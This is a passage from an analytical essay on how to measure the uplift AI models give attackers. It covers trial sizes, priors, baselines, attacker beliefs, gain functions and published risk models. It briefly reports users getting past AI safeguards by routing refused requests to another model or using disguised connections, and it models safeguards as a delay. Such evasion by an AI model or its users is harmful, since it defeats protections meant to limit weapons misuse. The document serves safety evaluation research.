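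The study's further criteria are harder to connect with uplift. One was whether the experts' estimates for plans written with the model exceeded the success rate of historical plots. A radiological plan therefore needs a 7% chance of delivering the weapon, while a chemical plan needs 55% because past chemical plotters got further. The criterion doesn't subtract the estimates for plans written without the model, so it measures how dangerous the plans are, which may have little to do with the model. Another criterion was whether people's conversations with the model contained instructional and technical keywords, and at least 96% of plans in every domain met it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against this kind of measure, which is easy to score but only loosely related to the ability in question.

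Anthropic's protocol trial counts a result as notable if participants average fewer than 1.8 critical failures. This cut-off can be wrong in both directions. If every participant had exactly one critical failure, the result would count as notable even though nobody had a working protocol. If a quarter of them had none and the rest had six each, the average would be 4.5, and the result would not count even though a quarter of the protocols were complete. For an attacker who can't repair errors, the share of protocols with no critical failures is a better score than the average.

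### Rare successes need large trials

All-or-nothing payoffs are often realistic, but measuring them takes large trials. A trial needs roughly 430 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10% at the usual 0.05 significance level. It needs about 730 at the 0.005 level that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new causal claims.

Active Site's trial had fewer than 80 participants in each arm. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rate without models was 7%, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 860 people would cost nearly $11 million. That estimate is probably too high because, according to METR, most of the costs are fixed.

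Trials that score partial progress need far fewer people than trials that count only complete successes. In the example where a model raises the chance of passing each of five doors from 0.5 to 0.7, a trial would need about 70 people per arm to detect the change if it counted complete successes, but about 18 if it compared average scores per door.

Researchers can get much of this precision without adopting the wrong payoff by estimating the chance of getting through each door and multiplying the results. If the doors are independent, this method estimates the 5.4-fold increase as precisely as counting complete successes would with five times as many participants. Everyone has to attempt every door, so people who fail at one need a correct starting point for the next. Active Site did this in part, since its participants could try to produce the virus without having joined the DNA themselves.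 But if hardly anyone gets through the hardest door, researchers still need many participants to estimate how much a model helps there.

### What a trial would have to record

An analyst can compute payoff uplift after a trial, even for a gain function that nobody considered beforehand, if the researchers record the following for each participant:

- The result of every step, including the steps after a failure.
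- The participant's stated probability that the plan or product will work, before the result is known and under a scoring rule that rewards honesty.
- Whether the participant would go ahead if success earned a bonus, failure cost money and declining was free.
- The time and money the participant spent, including on failed attempts.

Stated confidence needs correction before it is used in a calculation. Zhang and colleagues found that novices were overconfident both with and without models. When they said they were 100% sure, their average score was about 0.45 with models and 0.35 without. If these scores were chances of success, and a failure lost as much as a success gained, people who acted on such certainty would lose on average 10% of that amount with models and 30% without. Those with models also reported more confidence at every stage, so models might increase the number of attempts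 as well as their quality. Researchers should therefore also ask participants whether they would go ahead, because stated confidence doesn't measure how much risk they would accept.

Time can matter as much as success. In Active Site's cell-culture task, 69% of people with models succeeded and 55% of those without. The average time to success, counting people who never succeeded as using the whole period, was about 33 days with models and 39 without. Suppose that success is worth 1, each day of work has a fixed cost, and an adversary who expects to lose overall never starts:

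| Cost per day | Payoff, internet only | Payoff with models | Payoff uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0 (doesn't start) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A small daily cost makes the models more valuable because they save time as well as raising the chance of success. At twice that cost, the task is hardly worth starting even with a model, and most of the uplift disappears. A score that records only success would be 0.14 in every row. These figures are rough because participants worked on other tasks during the same days and the 95% intervals are wide: from 2 points in favour of the internet group to 28 in favour of the model group for success, and from 1 to 11 days for time saved.

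Detailed records also make it easier for analysts to see the results and then choose a payoff that supports the conclusion they want. An analyst with Active Site's data could report harm by counting whole workflows or a benefit by counting tasks. The researchers prevented this by registering their main outcome before participants started work. Researchers who report payoffs in a trial should register their gain functions beforehand too.

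## Choosing the prior and the baseline

Even after researchers register a gain function, they can change the result by changing their assumptions about what the adversary initially believes or what help the adversary already has.

The cancer test from Alvim and colleagues, which detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 7% of people without cancer, shows how much the starting belief matters. It was worth nothing to someone who only wanted to guess the diagnosis correctly when 1 person in 125 had cancer. If doctors give the same test to groups in which cancer is more common, its value changes:

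| Share with cancer | Right without the test | Right with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (1 in 125) | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.927 | 0.027 |
| 30% | 0.700 | 0.921 | 0.221 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.915 | 0.415 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.903 | 0.003 |
| 95% | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0 |

The value is zero if the share is below about 7% or above about 90%, because the best guess is then the same whatever the result. So the same model may show a large uplift when tested on undecided people and none when tested on people who already have good reason to be fairly sure.

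### Three meanings of "prior"

In the table, the share of people with cancer is both the probability the guesser assigns to cancer and its actual frequency. In an uplift evaluation these two can differ, and people might also use "prior" to mean the evaluator's own beliefs.

Suppose a box has one of two codes, and a chatbot can reveal which. An evaluator who doesn't know the code might give each a probability of 50% and calculate an uplift of 0.5. But if every thief already knows the code, the uplift is zero. An evaluator can just as easily underestimate uplift. A chemist who already knows the answers to her test questions learns nothing from the model, but a novice might learn a lot.

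The evaluator therefore needs beliefs about the adversary, in addition to beliefs about the secret. Suppose adversaries of kind i start with the belief β_i. After output y, they choose the action that looks best to them:

w_i(y) = the action w that maximizes Σ_x β_i(x) C(x, y) g(w, x)

How well this works out depends on π, the actual frequencies:

true expected payoff = Σ_y Σ_x π(x) C(x, y) g(w_i(y), x)

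If β_i equals π, this is the ordinary posterior g-vulnerability. The evaluator calculates the payoff with and without the model for each kind of adversary, then averages the differences, weighting each by how common that kind is.

Averaging users' beliefs before calculating the test's value gives wrong answers. Suppose half of the people using the cancer test see patients of whom 0.8% have cancer, and the other half see patients of whom 90% do. The test is worth almost nothing to either half, but the average belief is about 45%, which gives a calculated value of 0.37. Averaging can also hide value. If nine tenths of the users see patients of whom 0.8% have cancer and one tenth see patients of whom 50% do, the average belief is below 6%, which implies that the test is worthless, although it is worth 0.415 to one user in ten.

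Alvim and colleagues consider it unreasonable in many situations to treat all possibilities as equally likely, as an evaluator who knows little about adversaries might. They note that large studies have found people's choices of password to be far from uniform. For hazardous knowledge, nobody has a comparable survey of what would-be attackers believe. Researchers can ask trial participants for their best guess and their confidence before they consult any source, but this measures the participants' beliefs rather than attackers'. Researchers can also calculate the largest leakage over all priors, which gives an upper bound but not an estimate.

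### Novices and experts

The main dispute about weights is how much to give novices relative to experts. The argument for giving novices more is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill large numbers of people if given the chance. A population of 300 million would then contain 300 such people on average, while 200,000 biologists with doctorates would contain 0.2. If a model raised a novice's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points and an expert's by 30, it would add 0.3 expected successful attacks by novices and 0.06 by experts.

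On these numbers, experts matter more only if a model helps each of them at least 1,500 times as much as it helps a novice. A task with many steps can easily produce such a ratio. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and a model doubles a novice's chance at each step from 5% to 10%. The novice's chance of completing all five rises by only about one in 100,000. An expert has a 90% chance at each of four steps, and the model raises the chance at the fifth from 10% to 50%. The expert's chance of completing all five rises by 26 percentage points. In this example, the model adds about 0.05 attacks by experts and 0.003 by novices.

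The assumption that experts and novices are equally likely to have bad intentions is also doubtful. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in science. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. A state can hire experts, so it doesn't depend on the one in a million who already has bad intentions.

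Some people who favour studying experts argue that experts should benefit from a new model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer. If developers wait until novices succeed in a trial, they may find that experts have been getting substantial help for years. This is a good reason to test experts early, even if novices will eventually do most of the harm.

An evaluator who doesn't trust any set of weights could instead report the worst case, meaning the largest uplift to any kind of adversary considered. If a model gives an uplift of 0.5 to one adversary in a thousand and nothing to the rest, the average is 0.0005 and the worst case is 0.5. But the worst case doesn't reflect how many such adversaries there are. It also depends on which kinds of adversary the evaluator includes. For almost any useful fact, one can imagine someone who has everything else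 they need, and a model that supplies the fact gives that person a large uplift. The worst case is therefore informative only if the evaluator includes only people who plausibly exist. Reporting the uplift to each kind of adversary separately, along with how many of each kind are assumed to exist, lets readers who disagree about the weights redo the calculation.

### The users Anthropic investigated

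Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some rare evidence about who the users of concern are. It covers accounts that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biology cases. Anthropic believed it was the first company to publish evidence that people might be using its products to develop biological weapons.

The people in the biology cases were working scientists, several of them with links to state or military institutions. They used the models to plan studies, analyse data and write funding applications. A model drafted one entire application in about an hour. The scientists were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and they reached the models through resellers or disguised connections. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

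Anthropic had designed its biological filter mainly to keep novices from getting information that would help them make known weapons, not to stop people like these. The filter blocked some requests, but it barely interfered in two of the five cases because the work concerned new compounds with possible medical uses.

The way Anthropic selected these cases favors experts, so they don't show that most dangerous users are experts. Anthropic describes the cases in its report as the most notable and novel it has found, and says that they "aren't typical misuse". A novice who asks openly for a weapon and gets a refusal would be unlikely to be included. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because this search started from research institutions, it would mostly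 find scientists.

Outside experts doubted that the cases revealed a weapons programme. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who said that nobody could determine from this evidence how, if at all, the research was related to such a programme. Koblentz thought that the scientists might have evaded access controls because they wanted secrecy, but might equally have done so because they wanted to use the best tools available.

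The cases show that skilled people with access to laboratories will go to some trouble to get these models. This counts against the idea that experts have no use for a chatbot, and so against giving experts almost no weight. It is less clear how much the models helped. Anthropic estimated that one researcher, whom the filters had confined to older and weaker models, got mainly clerical help.

The report's cybersecurity cases suggest that less capable attackers deserve more weight in cybersecurity than the biology cases alone would indicate. A politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judges that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. It defines uplift here as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, in terms of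 speed, scale and depth. Its investigators could observe only what happened with AI, so the conclusion depends on their estimate of what would have happened without it.

### What the adversary already has

The biology cases also show why the internet alone can be the wrong baseline. One group of researchers used a platform whose developer had set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. For these users, the realistic alternative to Claude was another AI model. Gounder points out that Anthropic didn't say which model it was or whether it answered the requests.

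A baseline might also include a developer's own earlier models, or *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose an adversary's best expected payoff is as follows:

| Tools | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 0.10 |
| Internet and an open-weight model | 0.32 |
| Internet and a new model | 0.32 |
| Internet and both models | 0.34 |

The new model's payoff uplift is 0.22 if the baseline is the internet alone, and 0.02 if the baseline also includes the open-weight model. A developer deciding whether to withhold the new model should use the second figure, because withholding it would prevent at most 0.02 of uplift.

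But suppose the other model is not open-weight and belongs to a rival company that could also withdraw it. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds only 0.02 to what the other already offers. Together the two models add 0.24, and neither company's calculation includes most of it. A regulator with authority over both companies should compare a world with both models to a world with neither. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so evaluators have a stronger reason to treat open-weight models as a permanent part of the baseline than to treat a rival's online service that way.

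An available open-weight model doesn't belong in the baseline for an adversary who lacks the equipment or skill to run it, even if a professional team could use it easily.

### Ten small steps

Successive comparisons can hide a large total. Suppose a thief loses nothing by failing and has a 0.10 chance of opening a box with the internet alone. Ten models then come out in turn, each adding 0.03 to what the thief could achieve with the one before:

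| Release | Chance of success | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

A rule that flags any release that raises the thief's chance by 0.05 or more over the previous release would flag none of the ten, even though the chance has quadrupled by the last one. If the same rule used the internet as its baseline, it would flag the second release. A rule that flags any doubling of the previous chance would also flag none, because the largest step multiplies the chance by 1.3.

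Small steps are also hard to detect. At the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 1,800 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, but just over 30 in each arm to detect the rise from 0.10 to 0.40. A developer could therefore run ten well-conducted trials of ordinary size, find no significant difference in any of them, and still end up with a model that has a very large effect.

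If failure carries a penalty, comparing each release with the previous one can also misattribute the danger. Suppose the thief will try only if the chance of success is at least 35%. The first eight releases then have a payoff uplift of zero. The ninth raises the chance from 34% to 37%, so the thief now tries. That release appears to be the only dangerous step so far, although the earlier ones contributed most of the increase in the chance of success.

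These are good reasons for a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's tools of 2021 or Anthropic's models of 2023. A fixed baseline also stops a developer from excusing a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

The argument for a moving baseline is that a fixed one gradually stops being useful for decisions. Once free, downloadable models exceed a threshold set relative to 2021, nearly every new model will exceed it too. The threshold then can't distinguish a release that makes the world more dangerous from one that changes nothing. A fixed baseline is also hard to reproduce in a trial. Researchers can block chatbots, as Active Site did, but they can't easily remove everything published since 2021, including text written by AI.

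If the baseline changes over time, evaluators need to record how far it has moved. For example, Anthropic's conclusion that Fable 5 gives no cyber uplift relative to Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't establish how much Opus 4.8 adds to a search engine. Developers could avoid much of this dispute by publishing the estimated payoff for each set of tools, as in the table with the open-weight model, rather than a single difference. Readers could then subtract whichever baseline fits their question, but each set of tools would need an extra arm in the trial.

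### Adversaries with wrong beliefs

So far we have mostly assumed that the adversary's probabilities are accurate. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider dropped this assumption in *Belief in Information Flow*. In their main example, a password is A, B or C, and a usually reliable informant has told an attacker that it is A. The attacker gives A a probability of 98% and the others 1% each. The real password is C. The attacker tries A, fails, and now thinks that B and C are equally likely.

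By Shannon's measure the attacker has lost information, because uncertainty has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit. But the attacker is obviously better off. Clarkson and colleagues therefore measure accuracy instead of uncertainty:

information flow = log₂(belief in the truth afterwards / belief in the truth before)

In the example this is log₂(0.5/0.01), or 5.64 bits. That is more than anyone needs to store one of three passwords, because the attacker had so much to unlearn. (Glukhov and colleagues' leakage measure uses the same ratio.)

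The measure is negative when an output misleads. Suppose a program reports a secret bit correctly 99% of the time, and an attacker who thinks both values are equally likely sees a false report. The attacker becomes 99% sure of the wrong value. Uncertainty has fallen by 0.92 bits, so this is a leak by Shannon's measure. Clarkson and colleagues count it as −5.64 bits and call it *misinformation*.

More accurate beliefs can lead to a worse payoff. Suppose a thief thinks that codes A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, gains 1 by entering the right one and loses 1.5 by entering a wrong one. An attempt is worthwhile only if it is more than 60% likely to succeed, so the thief doesn't try. A chatbot then truthfully reveals whether the code is C. If it is, the thief enters C. If it isn't, the thief's belief in B rises to 62.5% and the thief enters B. But the code is actually A 80% of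 the time, and B or C 10% of the time each. The thief's true expected payoff therefore falls from 0 to −1, even though the thief's belief in the correct code rises whichever code it is.

Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi, in *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow*, brought wrong beliefs into the theory of vulnerability. Their adversary chooses the action that looks best and succeeds or fails according to the real probabilities. In one example, the secret is a number from 0 to 3, all equally likely, and the adversary trusts a tip about whether it is odd or even. The adversary may then also see the output of a program that identifies 0 and 3 exactly but can't tell 1 from 2:

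| Tip | Chance of success without the output | Chance of success with the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always right | 0.50 | 1 |
| Right 98% of the time | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Nearly always wrong | 0.02 | 0.52 |

Trusting the bad tip reduces the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.02. The program's output adds about 0.5 in every row, but it multiplies the misled adversary's chance by 24 and the well-informed adversary's by 2. A ratio therefore makes the output look most dangerous when used by the adversary least likely to succeed.

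Hamadou and colleagues conclude that deliberately confusing an adversary protects a secret well in some systems but hardly at all in others, where the output exposes the deception. The same is true of accidental confusion. If online forums are full of bad advice about a dangerous task, some people may be failing because they follow it, and an accurate chatbot would remove this protection. An evaluator who assumes that participants in the control arm start with correct beliefs would miss this source of uplift.

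An unreliable chatbot can have the opposite effect. A later paper, *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information* (Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone, 2016), observes that an output can increase an adversary's confidence in a misleading hypothesis. It nevertheless states as a theorem that leakage averaged over all outputs is never negative. An example shows that this is wrong under the paper's own definitions. Suppose a code is A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, but a thief thinks A is only 51% likely. Without advice, the thief enters A and succeeds 90% of the time. But because the thief is so unsure, an adviser who is right 70% of the time seems worth following, and following the advice lowers the thief's success rate to 70%.

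### False confidence

Wrong advice lowers the adversary's payoff most when it comes with unjustified confidence. In the Active Site trial, many participants with access to models requested the wrong pieces of DNA. They lost only time, but a real attacker might lose much more.

Suppose a thief gains 1 from success and loses 4 from failure, so an attempt is worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to succeed. A chatbot is right 60% of the time but sounds so confident that people think it is right 90% of the time. One thief has no other source of information and would have stayed at home. The chatbot persuades this thief to make an attempt, and the true expected payoff falls from 0 to −1. Another thief has a method that works 85% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.25. This thief switches to the chatbot's advice because it seems better, and the expected payoff also falls to −1.

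Both thieves would have been better off without the chatbot, but it raises the first thief's chance of opening the box from 0 to 0.6 and lowers the second's from 0.85 to 0.6. An evaluator who knows only that the chatbot is often wrong therefore can't tell whether it makes the public safer, because that also depends on whether the people it misleads would have made an attempt anyway.

For adversaries like these, the evaluator needs two calculations. The first uses the adversary's own beliefs to calculate the payoff they expect, which predicts who will try. The second uses the real probabilities to predict how many of those who try will succeed. This distinction matters in practice because Zhang and colleagues found that novices were overconfident.

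### Scoring one conversation

A developer assessing a model before release wants to know its average effect, while someone deciding whether to let a monitored conversation continue wants to know what that particular user has learned. Soares and colleagues show that a measure suited to estimating the average effect can give the wrong answer about a particular user.

In their example, a company lets people ask whether anyone in a health database has a certain disease. To protect privacy, its program gives the true answer two thirds of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. An adversary who starts out thinking both answers are equally likely sees "yes" and becomes two thirds sure that the true answer is yes. The company thinks this is too revealing, so it adds a second step that leaves every "no" unchanged and changes half of the "yes" answers to "no". In this case, it changes the "yes"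 to "no". An adversary who sees only the final "no" is five ninths sure that the true answer is no. Since five ninths is less than two thirds, the extra step seems to have helped.

But suppose the true answer is no. The adversary who saw "yes" would have guessed wrong, and the one who sees "no" guesses right, so here the extra step has exposed the secret. The company's comparison was flawed because it measured each adversary's success by that adversary's own beliefs. Averaged over all cases, the extra step does improve privacy, reducing the adversary's success rate from two thirds to seven twelfths.

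Soares and colleagues propose scoring both guesses against the best available knowledge of the secret, which avoids this mistake. The leakage from a single output can then be negative, and the developer can read a negative value as a sign that the output left the adversary worse off. When leakage is averaged over all outputs, the method gives the same results as the standard theory.

The method requires the monitor to know more about the secret than the user does. For an established laboratory procedure, a developer's experts can usually say whether the model's advice was right. They may not be able to for original research, like the work some of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases were planning. The monitor has to decide before anyone has tried the model's suggestion, when perhaps nobody knows whether it works.

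## Choosing the gain function

To predict what an adversary will do, an evaluator needs to know what the adversary wants as well as what they believe. Attackers rarely explain what they want in useful detail, so the evaluator has to build the gain function from parts and look for evidence on each one.

### The parts of a payoff

Suppose a thief may open a box completely, open only its outer compartment, or fail. If p is the chance of complete success and q the chance of partial success, an attempt is worth on average

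p × (value of success) + q × (value of partial success) − (cost of trying) − (1 − p − q) × (penalty for failure)

The thief makes the attempt if this is more than they would get from the best alternative, which could be another crime, a legal job or staying home.

Say that success is worth 100 coins, partial success 20 and the alternative 8, and that trying costs 10 and failing costs another 20. Without a chatbot, p is 0.2 and q is 0.4, so an attempt is worth 10 coins. With one, p is 0.5 and q is 0.3, so an attempt is worth 42. The payoff uplift is 32 coins. If the evaluator has one of the five numbers wrong, the true uplift is different:

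| Component | Assumed value | Uplift if the true value is half | Uplift if it is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of success | 100 | 9 | 62 |
| Value of partial success | 20 | 31 | 30 |
| Cost of trying | 10 | 32 | 24 |
| Penalty for failure | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Best alternative | 8 | 32 | 26 |

The value of success matters most here because the chatbot mainly raises the chance of complete success. The cost of trying makes no difference if the thief would try with or without the chatbot.

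But an evaluator's errors may be much larger than a factor of two. Tools have prices, so the evaluator can probably estimate the cost of trying fairly well, but could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about how much a thief dreads prison. If the penalty is really 200 coins, the thief takes the alternative with or without the chatbot, and the uplift is zero.

The value of success is easiest to estimate for attackers who want money. For others, we can estimate it roughly from the effort they are willing to make. The risk model of Clymer and colleagues includes experts' estimates of how long novices would spend on an attempt. If a thief will work for four months for a 10% chance of success, success must be worth at least 40 months of work to them. But if the thief wrongly believes the chance is 50%, success need only be worth 8 months. So we can infer the value of success from effort only if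 we also know the attacker's beliefs.

Partial success would matter more if a model mostly helped people get partway to their goal. Evaluators could learn what partial success is worth by finding out what past attackers did with incomplete results, such as whether thieves who copied part of a database managed to sell it.

The penalty for failure varies a lot between kinds of attack. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) points out that if a tenth of an attacker's attempts fail because a model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter et al., 2025) likewise argues that attackers can repeat or adjust a failed attack with minimal consequences. Both papers are about attacks over computer networks. Someone who has to buy equipment and work in a rented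 room may be caught after a single mistake, so wrong advice can do them much more harm. Arrest records can help estimate this penalty, but an attacker's decision depends on the risk they perceive.

### Evidence from what attackers adopt

If a tool would clearly raise attackers' payoffs and they don't use it, the evaluator has probably misunderstood the payoffs. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) makes this argument about phishing, in which scammers send emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models write such emails cheaply and fluently, and they take little skill to use. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group's count of phishing attacks dropped suddenly that year, which the group attributed to the closure of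 a service that gave away free web domains.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited the number of attacks. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails clumsy on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste no time on the rest. If Herley is right, a test that scores a model's emails by how convincing they are uses the wrong gain function.

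Guo, Potter and colleagues cite figures that suggest the opposite, including a 135% increase in social engineering attacks after ChatGPT became popular and a 260% increase in voice phishing in 2023. Neither set of figures shows what caused the changes, and both are old enough to be weak evidence about current models. Evaluators should therefore track adoption over time and ask what else an attacker needs before assuming that help with one step is valuable.

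### Adding up different adversaries

If an evaluator uses a different gain function for each kind of adversary, the sum of the payoff uplifts has no fixed meaning. This follows from the rules that Alvim and colleagues prove for changing a gain function.

Adding the same number to every gain leaves the additive leakage unchanged, as in the example of the patron who paid the thief for showing up. A bonus that depends only on the secret, such as 5 coins whenever the true code is A, also leaves it unchanged, because the bonus raises the expected payoff equally with and without the chatbot. An evaluator can therefore ignore any payoff the adversary would receive regardless of what they do.

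Multiplying every gain by 10, however, makes the leakage ten times as large. The adversary still makes all the same choices, so no observation of those choices can tell the evaluator which scale is right. This does no harm when comparing two AI models for one adversary, but it does when there are several. Suppose a thief wants the money in a box and a zealot wants the box open on principle, and each values success at 1:

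| | Uplift to the thief | Uplift to the zealot | Total | Total if the zealot values success at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Doubling the zealot's scale reverses the ranking of the two models, although neither adversary would behave any differently.

One could fix the scales by convention. Alvim and colleagues, for a different purpose, consider only gain functions in which the payoff from any one action varies by at most 1 across the possible secrets. Without some such limit, the largest possible additive leakage would be infinite. Used to compare people, though, this convention would treat a bored teenager as having as much at stake as a fanatic. One could also measure each uplift by what the adversary would pay for the model, but then a rich attacker counts for more than a poor one with the same abilities and intentions.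 Both conventions compare how much attackers care, which a developer has no reason to measure for its own sake.

### Payoff and harm

What a developer does have reason to care about is harm to other people, and harm can be put on a single scale whoever causes it. Let h(w, x) be the harm to others from action w when the secret is x. The adversary chooses actions using g, and the rest of the world suffers h:

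harm uplift = (expected h from what the adversary does with the model) − (expected h from what the adversary does without it)

The theorem that information never lowers the expected payoff doesn't apply to harm, because the adversary isn't choosing actions to maximize h. A model can therefore raise the adversary's payoff while reducing the harm. Suppose a thief who doesn't know the combination to a locked box would break through the wall behind it. The thief would get 100 coins at a cost of 30, and the owner would lose the 100 coins and pay 200 more for repairs. If the model supplies the combination, the thief takes the same 100 coins at a cost of 5. The payoff rises from 70 to 95 coins, while the harm falls from 300 to 100.

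Harm can also rise while the payoff barely changes. Suppose another thief makes 50 coins by robbing a shop's cash box, and a chatbot enables the thief to make 51 by robbing a hospital's medicine cabinet instead. The payoff uplift is 1 coin, but patients go without their medicine. Victims often lose more than attackers gain. Guo, Potter and colleagues note that a million-dollar theft can damage a company's reputation and cost it far more in market value and future revenue.

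Payoff and harm differ less for attackers who want to hurt people, since they gain more when they do more harm. The two can differ widely for thieves and spies.

Safety decisions should be based on harm, because preventing harm is the reason for withholding or restricting a model. Evaluators still need the gain function to predict who will attack. If the payoff uplift is exactly zero, the adversary's old plan is still a best choice, so a rational adversary has no reason to change it and the harm should stay the same, unless the adversary was indifferent between two plans. Evaluators can't assume this when the payoff uplift is small but not zero, as the hospital example shows.

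### Risk models with numbers

Four published risk models put numbers or formulas on these quantities:

| Risk model | Main formula | What it measures | What decides the number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Attempts × damage per success × chance of success | Harm | Fixed in advance |
| Murray and colleagues | Attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage | Harm | Experts' estimates |
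| Carlini and colleagues | Profit per victim × number of victims − cost | Attacker's payoff | Whether the attack is profitable |
| Guo, Potter and colleagues | Chance of success × value − cost | Payoffs of attacker and defender | Whether the attack is profitable |

Clymer and colleagues make the chance of success depend on the time t that an attacker invests. If a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage per success and f(t) the distribution of time invested, then

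uplift = a × D × ∫ [p_with(t) − p_without(t)] f(t) dt

The risk model treats safeguards as a delay. Testers measure how long it takes to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the model adds that time to a real attacker's work, on the assumption that the attacker makes the same requests. Suppose every thief spends four months on an attempt, which has a 10% chance of success without the assistant. With an unprotected assistant, the chance is 5% after one month, 15% after two and 30% after four. If getting past the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work, the thief has only two months for the rest, and the chance of success is 15%. With ten attempts a year and damage of 1,000 coins per success, the safeguards cut the uplift in expected damage from 2,000 coins a year to 500.

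The formula understates uplift when safeguards are very strong. If they take up three quarters of the thief's time, the chance of success is 5%, compared with 10% without the assistant, and the calculated uplift is −500 coins. A sensible thief would stop using the assistant, so an analyst should use whichever chance is higher. Uplift then can't fall below zero.

Murray and colleagues let AI change all four factors in their formula. They built nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a powerful state, and expressed the expected yearly losses in dollars. Their efficacy ratio compares the chances of success with and without AI. They combine it with

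volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) / (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

Leaving aside uncertainty in the estimates, expected harm is multiplied by the efficacy ratio, the volume uplift and the change in damage per success. If each is 2, expected harm is eight times as large, whereas the efficacy ratio alone would account for only a doubling.

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI models of October 2025, most of all in phishing. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause. The estimates for all nine scenarios came from a language model simulating several cybersecurity experts. Its rationale for the phishing result included AI's ability to write personalized emails, the kind of help that Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspected makes little difference.

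Expected losses fell in the scenarios for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but these results are weak evidence that AI makes any attacker less dangerous. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder the attackers, yet a skilled spy can stop using a tool that doesn't help. Murray and colleagues also attribute part of the fall to the simulated experts' failure to reproduce the long tails of the baseline estimates.

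Nine human experts also made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but some of the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their estimates are least certain for quantities that depend on how many attackers there are and what they want, which no test of a model can measure.

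Guo, Potter and colleagues use a rule that derives the number of attacks from the attackers' payoffs, which neither harm model does. An attack that costs C and brings in V with probability p is worthwhile only if p is greater than C/V. At a 5% chance of success, attackers will attack only targets worth more than 20 times the cost of an attack. If AI doubles the chance to 10%, targets worth between 10 and 20 times the cost become worthwhile too. Halving the cost instead would have the same effect. So a given efficacy ratio may lead to many new attacks or almost none, depending on how many targets are in that range.

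### Why cheap labour exposes neglected targets

Carlini and colleagues use their formula to explain why criminals usually attack popular software. An attacker must pay to find a flaw before earning anything from it. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attacks on it tend to lose money. If AI makes the work cheap enough, less popular programs become profitable targets too.

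The same reasoning applies to boxes. Suppose a thief who finds a flaw in a type of lock can open every box that has one, for a profit of 1 coin per box, and a chatbot cuts the cost of finding flaws to a hundredth:

| | Popular lock | Rare lock |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes with this lock | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of finding a flaw without the chatbot | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Payoff without the chatbot | 800,000 | 0 (not attempted) |
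| Cost of finding a flaw with the chatbot | 2,000 | 50 |
| Payoff with the chatbot | 998,000 | 950 |
| Payoff uplift | 198,000 | 950 |
| Additional boxes opened | 0 | 1,000 |

Nearly all of the payoff uplift comes from the popular lock, where the thief saves money on a crime that would have happened anyway, but all the additional harm comes from the rare lock. If there are a thousand types of rare lock, a million more people lose what was in their boxes.

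Carlini and colleagues make a similar argument about how attackers treat victims. Until now, a criminal could either study one rich victim closely or treat millions identically, because studying each one took too much human labour. With cheap machine labour, criminals no longer have to choose, so people who were never worth their personal attention may start to receive it.

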